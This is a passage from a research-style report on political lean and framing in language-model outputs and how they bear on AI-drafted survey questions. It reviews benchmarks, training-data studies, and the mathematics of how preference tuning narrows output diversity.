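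Two models can favour opposite sides of some issues even when the average divergence is this low. Suppose one model writes in favour of a policy 60 percent of the time and against it 40 percent of the time, and another does the reverse. Their pooled labels have an entropy of 1 and each model's own labels have an entropy of about 0.97, so the divergence is only 0.03. Röttger and colleagues found the largest differences on two issues in Chinese politics. The two Chinese model families, Qwen and DeepSeek, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were critical.

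### How far instructions can override a default

A designer who knows a model's default stance can ask for the opposite stance. In IssueBench this usually worked. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly supportive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt presented the issue as good, and mainly critical texts on 197 when the prompt presented it as bad. The two weakest models followed the prompt's stance on only about 58 percent of issues. Some of the failures are reasonable, such as not writing in support of domestic violence.

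The models also hedged. On 77 of the positive issues and 86 of the negative ones, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the requested side but mentioned the other. This is often good in an essay, but it could blur the differences between survey framings, because a question meant to stress one consideration might also include the counterargument.

On issues where the models more often wrote purely supportive texts by default, they less often wrote purely critical ones when asked to (correlation −0.58). A designer who asks for a case for and a case against may therefore get a stronger case for the side the model already favours.

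### A newer test in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues adapted IssueBench to the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", from three popular websites that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined these with 77 of the IssueBench templates, translated into Swedish, and again used neutral, positive and negative versions. This gave 24,717 prompts for each of six current models, or 148,302 responses in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the stance of each response. The researchers have not yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

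The table shows on how many propositions at least half of a model's responses to neutral prompts got the same label.

| Model | Any clear tendency (of 107) | Supportive | Neutral or balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 59 | 50 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 21 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 38 | 11 |

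No model wrote mainly against any proposition, even the ones about leaving the European Union and leaving NATO, probably because the prompts meant to be neutral were not very neutral. One of them asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments for only one side. This makes OpenAI's result more impressive, because its model usually stayed balanced even when the wording invited a one-sided text. The table shows how readily each model takes a side but not which way it leans, because "supportive" means agreeing with the proposition as worded, and the propositions point in different political directions.

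For a more detailed comparison, Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) and averaged the scores. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its score is

$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} \approx -0.46$$

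The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed on several questions about migration and crime:

| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Sweden should introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| The Gender Recognition Act should be repealed | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Burqas and niqabs should be banned in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
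| Children should be eligible for prison sentences | +1.40 | +0.63 |

Grok was more conservative than the others on all five propositions. It opposed the progressive gender proposition and supported the conservative one, which looks like a political lean. The other five models wrote in favour of both, which looks more like going along with whatever the prompt proposed. If survey drafting works the same way, a designer who describes a topic as a proposal, such as "a ban on burqas", could get questions that favour the proposal whatever its politics.

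### Why closeness to the Social Democrats was not significant

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the distance between each model and each of the eight parties in Sweden's parliament:

$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_i - p_i|$$

Here *b* is the model's average score on a proposition and *p* is the party's answer, which is −2, −1, +1 or +2. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52, but another party was often almost as close. Grok, for example, was only about 0.002 closer to the Social Democrats than to the centre-right Moderates.

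Eight parties make 28 pairs to compare for each model, so some differences would look significant by chance alone. The researchers therefore used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. None of the differences remained significant. The models could still be slightly closer to some parties than others, since 97 propositions may be too few to detect a small lean.

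The measure also has the same problem as the comparison with US voters. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on everything, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. It would look closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics.

The result may also be weaker in Sweden because the political centre is different there. Bruinsma and colleagues note that Sweden is generally further left than the United States on taxes and welfare, so a text that sounds left-wing to Americans may sound moderate to Swedes.

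### Length and balance

One OpenAI model was the most balanced in the Swedish study, but another was the most one-sided in the *Washington Post* test that The Decoder reported. The *Post*'s 30-word limit may explain part of the difference, since the Swedish texts could be several hundred words long.

A model that is usually neutral can still lean mostly one way when it isn't. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an evaluation in which almost a quarter of chatbots' answers about the news failed a neutrality check, and ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right. A designer who asks for hundreds of questions could find that most are neutral and nearly all the rest lean the same way.

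### Framing in news summaries

Two studies of news summaries come closer to measuring framing. Writing a summary is like writing a survey question in that the writer has to choose what to keep and leave out almost everything else.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 short summaries of BBC articles written by 27 systems, mostly older ones such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. It counted a summary as framed if it put an identifiable interpretation on the event, for instance through loaded wording, selective emphasis or blame. In one case, the human-written summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a system wrote that a "growing scandal" over meat had hit the country.

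A jury of three OpenAI models labelled the summaries by majority vote. An expert then labelled 320 of them, and agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels but judged 16.3 percent of the "not framed" ones to be framed as well. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the results. If *s* is the share of summaries that the jury called framed, the corrected rate is

$$0.778\,s + 0.163\,(1-s)$$

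The human-written summaries had a rate of about 53 percent for political news and 31 percent for health and science. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate for political news, and many did for health and science. The correction keeps every rate between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, so the differences between systems look smaller than in the jury's labels.

Further training on the BBC summaries lowered the rate of framing by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that training on good examples can reduce it. The study measured how often framing occurred but not which way it leaned, so a "growing scandal" counts the same as a partisan angle. The results give designers a reason not to assume that a capable model's short texts contain less framing than a journalist's.

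### Does a model that labels news evenly also write evenly?

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared how nine models judge the slant of news with how they write news themselves. The models labelled 12,000 articles as left, centre or right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with AllSides, a service that rates the slant of American news, on 48 percent of articles, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. All the commercial models used the centre label too often.

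The models then summarised 1,000 other articles in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro judged the slant of every summary. The table shows the share it placed on the requested side.

| Model | Asked for a left-leaning summary | Asked for a right-leaning summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 61% |
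| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 7% |

Most of the failed texts were centrist, and few had the opposite slant. Skill at labelling slant was a poor predictor of skill at writing with it. Grok's labels matched those of AllSides less often than Claude's or GPT-5's did, yet Grok was by far the best at writing with a requested slant. A model's ability to recognise slant is therefore weak evidence that it can write a balanced set of left- and right-leaning framings.

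These figures depend heavily on the judge, Gemini, which was one of the models that overused the centre label. Some of the summaries it placed there may have had a slant it missed. It may also miss right-wing slant more often than left-wing slant, as the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested did with far-right news. But it placed 83 percent of Grok's right-leaning summaries on the right, so it can detect right-wing slant that is strong enough. The other models probably wrote milder right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones, though the difference is probably smaller than the table suggests.

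A difference in tasks may explain why summaries drift to the centre while IssueBench contains one-sided texts. A model writing a summary has a source article to follow, while a model writing an essay from a bare topic has to supply the considerations itself. Drafting survey questions from a topic is more like writing the essay. Giving the model a balanced briefing paper would make the task more like writing a summary, though nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the questions more balanced.

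### Survey questions written by models

The few studies of model-written questionnaires mostly test whether the questions are clear and well built. Adhikari and colleagues come closest to studying slant, because they had people rate bias. For the political-trust questionnaire, GPT-4o had summaries of recent news and ten questions from existing surveys as background. After interviewing 50 simulated respondents, it suggested changes to ten statements.

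Two groups, 238 Americans with degrees in subjects such as politics and sociology and 13 experts, rated GPT-4o's statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more bias. The lay raters gave the first drafts 3.50 and the revised versions 3.48, which is no real difference. The experts gave the drafts 2.83 and the revisions 3.13, so in their view GPT-4o's review made its statements more biased.

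In this study, "biased" meant leading or not impartial, and the raters did not say which political side a statement favoured. They also had no human-written statements on political trust for comparison, so the scores can't show whether GPT-4o did better or worse than a human designer. Some raters seem to have judged content instead of wording. One preferred a statement because the government "clearly does not fully execute all their promises". About half of the lay raters and 61 percent of the experts leaned left, and they may have been less likely to notice a left-wing slant than a right-wing one.

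As with the statement about Congress, GPT-4o changed the framing of another draft statement without using a loaded word. It replaced the claim that the government's policies were effectively addressing the nation's key problems with the claim that "some" policies effectively address "economic, healthcare, and educational challenges". The new statement is much easier to agree with, because almost any government has some effective policies. It also leaves out problems, such as crime and immigration, that some voters would put first.

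In *AI for Survey Design*, Fuchs, Haensch and Weber (2026) ran a larger test at LMU Munich. They used three styles of prompt to have five models write questions on work, living conditions, national politics and recent politics. According to their poster, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, 612 of the 900 questions were valid. They scored the questions with the Survey Quality Predictor, which estimates how well a question measures what it is meant to measure. It uses about 60 features, such as the number of words, the answer scale and whether there is an introduction.

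Prompts that told the model to reason step by step gave the best scores. They also led the models to add an introduction to 90 percent of the questions, compared with 12 percent for a plain request. An introduction can make a question clearer, but it is also an obvious place for framing, since the model decides what to tell people before they answer. The tool estimates quality from form and language, and does not measure political slant. Replacing "assistance to the poor" with "welfare" would probably barely change a question's score.

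*Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) tested ChatGPT's feedback on draft survey questions and judged it valuable even for an average user. This study too concerns the quality of the questions, not their political slant.

The closest thing to a direct measurement is GPT-5.6 Sol's labelling of its own questions in *From Constitutions to Control*, but a model may not recognise slant in its own wording. Adhikari and colleagues warn that the centre-left lean of language models could affect political questionnaires, and call for further checks.

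For now, survey researchers rely mainly on human review. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American pollsters' association, rates question drafting as one of the less risky uses of AI because experts usually revise the questions before the public sees them. It also warns of subtle biases from the training data and of too much trust in a model's wording. Expert review has to cover the whole set, because a reviewer who reads questions one at a time can't see that 70 of 100 stress the same concern.

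## Where does the lean come from, and is it always a fault?

Political lean can enter a language model at several stages, and no study seems to have measured how much each one contributes. The training text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, later training usually strengthens the lean, and the language of the prompt can change it. Some of the lean may follow from well-supported facts, and that part is not a fault. A lean in the choice of values a text mentions is harder to defend, and it matters more for survey questions.

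### The training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three openly documented models. They used two language models to classify between 145,000 and 474,000 documents per dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
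| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base model | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base model | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 93 percent of the documents in every dataset were neutral, so small sorting errors matter. If the sorters wrongly labelled 1 percent of the Pile's neutral documents as left-leaning, those documents would make up about a fifth of its left-leaning total. The sorters could also have undercounted left-leaning documents, because in a test on news articles they missed 41 percent of left-leaning articles and only 25 percent of right-leaning ones.

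Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' stances, and most base models already showed the pattern. However, eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that the text caused the stances.

An experiment on a different kind of slant does show that training text can have this effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, further trained Meta's Llama 2 on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect.

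### Raters, reward models and company rules

In preference tuning, developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers the way the human or machine judges would. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

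Here *π* is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, *β* sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. For a left-leaning answer *L* and a right-leaning answer *R*, it follows that

$$\ln\frac{\pi_r(L)}{\pi_r(R)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(L)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(R)} + \beta\,(r_L - r_R)$$

Measured in log-odds, the tuned model's lean is the base model's lean plus the reward model's. Suppose a base model gives the left-leaning answer 55 percent of the time and the right-leaning one 45 percent. If the reward model adds 1 to the log-odds of the left-leaning answer, that answer's share rises to 77 percent.

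There is evidence that both pretraining and preference training contribute to the lean. Rozado found that base models' policy recommendations for the United States were mostly left-leaning, though usually less so than those of chat models. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics.

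A reward model's preferences come partly from the human judges and partly from the language model it starts out as. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". This example shows a difference in values rather than a left–right lean.

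On attitudes to countries, the evidence points more firmly to later training. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), six of seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 on a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favour China, while the chat version scored +2.91. Later training includes example answers and company rules as well as human ratings, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of them caused the change.

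Company rules are the easiest source to change. Earlier tests found that an instruction to be neutral reduced the slant readers saw. Developers can also build balance into training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gave unhelpful answers no reward and gave helpful answers a larger reward when their framing was more balanced. This training made the model treat the two sides substantially more consistently.

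### Country and language

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Each model described 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable each description was on a five-point scale.

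Western models were more favourable than others to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly critical of figures opposed to the Chinese state. Among the American models, Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while Grok was more favourable to figures who stressed national sovereignty. Buyl and colleagues used a version of Gemini from November 2024, however, and later tests using American political questions placed Gemini closest to neutral.

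The study's evidence does not fully support its title. Buyl and colleagues knew where each company was based, but they did not measure what its staff believed or try to identify causes.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the developer's country from the prompt's language. They took 30 issues about China from US news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They put each issue into 100 writing requests, in three versions and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model across four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the stance of every text. The table covers the issues about China.

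| Model | Against, English | Against, Chinese | In favour, English | In favour, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 33.4% | 17.9% | 11.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 39.7% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34.1% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 27.1% | 10.8% | 12.8% | 39.0% |

In English, DeepSeek wrote critically about as often as GPT-4o-mini. In Chinese, all four models became less critical and more supportive. Over all 60 issues, changing the language shifted stances slightly more than changing the developer's country (average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.066 versus 0.056), though the developer's country mattered more on many of the US issues. Lim and Röttger warn that "country" here also reflects differences in training text and tuning, so their results don't show what causes the pattern.

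The training text is a plausible explanation for why models' answers differ between languages. Waight and colleagues tested commercial models in the main languages of 37 countries. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English.

Language also affects the left–right lean. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English, and more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. A designer who drafts the same consultation in two languages could therefore get different leans from the same model.

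### Does training for truth produce a left lean?

Fulay and colleagues also tested whether training a model to prefer true statements affects its politics. They took four datasets of correct and incorrect statements, covering science, encyclopedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday facts, and removed the little political content they found. They then used each dataset to train Pythia base models of three sizes as reward models. The trained models scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

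The result varied widely by topic. Each number in the table is the overall lean from the regression plus the adjustment for that topic. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The scale is arbitrary, so only the signs and relative sizes matter.

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
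| Immigration | −0.101 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

The gap on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strong, is less than a third of the gap on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. If the lean simply reflected the facts, the gap should be larger on climate change.

The lean may also come from the base models. Pythia's training data, the Pile, had the most lopsided ratio of the base-model datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined, and reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Fulay and colleagues, who leave the cause open, also considered whether true statements and left-leaning statements share a writing style, but found little support for this except in the dataset of everyday facts.

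No later study seems to have repeated the experiment, and the Pythia models are small and old. But the lean usually grew with model size, and *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found the same using the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties.

### Is a left lean inevitable?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Avoiding harm and treating people fairly are central to left-wing morality, while companies' training rules leave out values that conservatives stress more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. An honest model must also follow the best evidence, and people on the far right more often deny climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. On this view, removing the lean would make models less harmless or less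 honest, so researchers should stop treating it as a defect.

Hagendorff is right that a model should not give a false claim equal weight to make its answers look balanced. But this applies only to disputes that evidence can settle, and the rest of the argument is weaker.

A rule against harm does not settle most political disputes, because both sides appeal to harm. Supporters of longer prison sentences want to protect future victims, and opponents point to the damage prison does to inmates and their families. Leaving loyalty and authority out of the rules is also a choice. If developers could add them, the lean results from the current rules and is not a necessary feature of a harmless model.

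Hagendorff also suggests that the lean comes from later training, not the original text. The evidence from base models is mixed, but Rozado's results and the study of training data both suggest that some of the lean is there from the start.

Caution about harm may push a model to the right. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models leaned left on the general principles in a Swiss voting-advice quiz but centre-right on actual referendum bills. One proposed explanation is that models reject more proposals from either side when the trade-offs are concrete, which favours the status quo. Training for harmlessness may encourage these rejections.

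Honesty alone also can't explain why the lean changes with the language, since the facts are the same in English and Turkish. Not all models lean strongly, either. American readers rated Gemini's answers as close to neutral, and nothing in those tests suggests that this was because the answers were less honest.

Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to lower inequality and better public health. Even if those governments' policies caused these outcomes, people can disagree about how much tax or lost economic growth to accept for more equality.

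### Can a model be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that full neutrality is impossible because a moderate position is still political, saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told Dolan that neutrality cannot even be defined (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

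But neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Method | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | The choice of information can still be slanted |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
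| Output transparency | A label tells the user that an answer is one-sided | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Consistent answers can still be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own views | It can reinforce those views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Users who know about a bias may still be swayed |
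| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leans | Most current models lean the same way |

Refusal and avoidance don't help a survey designer, who has to ask something. Mirroring each respondent's views would hide the framing effects the designer wants to measure. Reasonable pluralism is more promising, because a set of questions can include many views even if each question can express only one.

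Fisher and colleagues also tested current models. GPT-4o refused all 30 harmful political questions and presented several reasonable views in 99.3 percent of its answers to questions of political opinion. This is some evidence against Hagendorff, since one model did both. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75 percent agreement.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and in December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting this into contracts. The order covers government purchases, not the models companies sell to the public. Wider rules could face legal trouble because, as Fisher and colleagues note, the US Constitution protects companies' speech too.

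### Facts and values in a survey question

A question about a carbon tax might begin by saying that burning fossil fuels warms the climate. In the United States this statement helps the side that favours the tax, but it is well supported, and cutting it for balance would make the question less informative. The question might also mention future generations but leave out the heating bills of poor households. Climate science does not justify that choice, because both concerns are real and people weigh them differently.

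Evidence can rule out a framing that depends on a false claim, but it cannot determine what share of the questions each remaining framing should get.

A question can also lean even if every statement in it is true. A question about the minimum wage could mention higher pay for workers or higher costs for small firms, and choosing which to mention is a value judgement. Claims about a policy's effects need particular care. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) warns that people may mistake a model's prediction about an economic effect for a summary of the research when it partly reflects assumptions from the model's training. A designer can check such a claim against published studies.

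## Why does preference tuning narrow what models say, and can training undo it?

Preference tuning narrows what a model writes because it can turn a modest majority among the judges into near-certainty in the output. If 60 percent of judges prefer one answer to another, training with typical settings pushes a model towards giving that answer about 98 percent of the time. Judges also prefer familiar text, which narrows the output further. Narrowing also has other causes. In one openly documented family of models, much of it happened during supervised fine-tuning, and even base models can converge on stock answers when a prompt presents them as assistants. New training methods restore a good part of the lost range, but somewhat reduce quality or how well the model follows instructions. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on survey questions.

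### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the choices that judges made between pairs of answers. They usually assume that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If a share *p* of the judges prefers answer *A* to answer *B*, the rewards satisfy

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60/40 split therefore gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

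Developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here *π₀* is the starting model, *π* is the tuned model, and the second sum is the KL divergence between them. The divergence is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and *β* sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

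At the best trade-off, shifting a little more probability from *B* to *A* brings no further gain, because the extra reward equals the extra penalty:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

Replacing the reward gap with the judges' split and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

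This is the relation used earlier to explain how a reward model adds to a base model's lean, except that *β* multiplied the reward there and is the weight of the penalty here.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) and report that developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts the exponent between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the tuned model gives the majority's answer if the starting model gives both answers equally often.

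| Judges' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Suppose the two answers are framings of the question about approving powerful AI systems, one about accidents and one about government power. In the earlier invented example, 62 percent of the public supported the rule under the first framing and 41 percent under the second. If the questions matched the judges' split, with 60 percent using the first framing and 40 percent the second, pooled support would be 53.6 percent. After tuning at *β* = 0.1, pooled support would be 61.6 percent, and the effective number of framings would fall from 1.96 to 1.09.

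The same thing happens when there are more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education and training, 15 percent a universal basic income and 10 percent lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model was equally likely to give each answer before tuning and *β* = 0.1, the fully tuned model would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99 percent of the time.

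### What the calculation leaves out

Real training may not reach these figures, because the formula assumes that developers train until no improvement is possible and that one reward score can represent all the judges. Judges also compare long answers that differ in accuracy, tone and length, not only framing. If framing barely affects their choices, the split on framing is close to 50/50 and training has less of a preference to amplify, although at *β* = 0.01 even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

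Amplifying the majority can also be useful because it removes raters' random errors. Raters disagree 37 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. On value questions, however, the disagreement is often real, and the designer wants to keep it.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty counteracts it. The formula supports the second account, since a model trained without the penalty would give the highest-scoring answer every time.

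A heavier penalty is still a poor fix, because it keeps the model closer to its starting distribution. Suppose the starting model gives answer *A* 90 percent of the time and 60 percent of judges prefer *A*. At *β* = 1, the tuned model gives *A* 93 percent of the time, far above the judges' 60 percent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty can carry over the starting model's bias in this way even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

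*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero if the starting model could give all of them, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is of little use to a survey designer, because a framing with a probability of 0.0001 percent would turn up about once in a million questions.

### The judges' taste for familiar text

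Judges may also prefer an answer just because it feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and reports it in datasets of human preferences. According to the summary of this evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), people tended to choose the response that a base model gave the higher probability, even when both were equally correct.

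Suppose two framings are equally good, but one is more common in ordinary writing, so the base model produces it 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that 55 percent of judges pick it, purely because it is familiar. At *β* = 0.1 the odds become

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{10} \approx 11.2$$

and the common framing takes up 92 percent of the output. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, because the taste for familiar text really is present in the judges' choices.

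Zhang and colleagues offer typicality bias as an alternative to explanations that attribute the narrowing to the training algorithm, but in this calculation the narrowing depends on both. With the same judges and *β* = 1, the common framing's share would rise only from 60 to 65 percent.

Replacing human judges with models may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge. It also cites evidence that when AI judges seem to prefer their own writing, they are favouring text that they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because very improbable text is often incoherent. But it would also lead a judge to mark down a framing that is improbable because few people have written about it.

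### Where one family of models lost its range

Early research on narrowing focused on RLHF. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned with human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups when answering opinion surveys. According to Skobelev and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses in an instruction-following task.

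Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of output diversity at each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and the intermediate versions. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions on contested topics. Each version wrote 16 responses to every prompt.

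The versions belong to three lines with the same base model:

- The developers fine-tuned the Think line on about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from judged pairs without a separate reward model and in theory has the same optimum as RLHF. Last came reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers.
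- The Instruct line began from the fine-tuned Think model. The developers retrained it on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then put it through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart these lists were for responses to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

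| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The majority-amplification formula applies to the DPO stage, which reduced the Think line's variety by only 4 points. Most of that line's loss came earlier, when it learned to copy two models whose answers to the same question were very similar. The broader data used for the Instruct line restored a median of 40 percent of the variety the Think model had lost in fine-tuning. DPO then removed much of what had been restored, and the two lines ended at about the same level.

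Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data largely determines when and how sharply a model loses diversity, but not how much diversity remains at the end. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from the Think model instead of the base model. The training stage that reduces diversity also varies between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

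### Varied wording, similar meaning

The final Olmo models could vary their wording while repeating similar ideas. When the Think model wrote stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across the tasks, the Vendi Score of 16 responses, which estimates how many are effectively distinct, dropped from about 3.4 to 1.8. A designer who reads 16 differently worded questions from such a model might have the equivalent of only two distinct ones.

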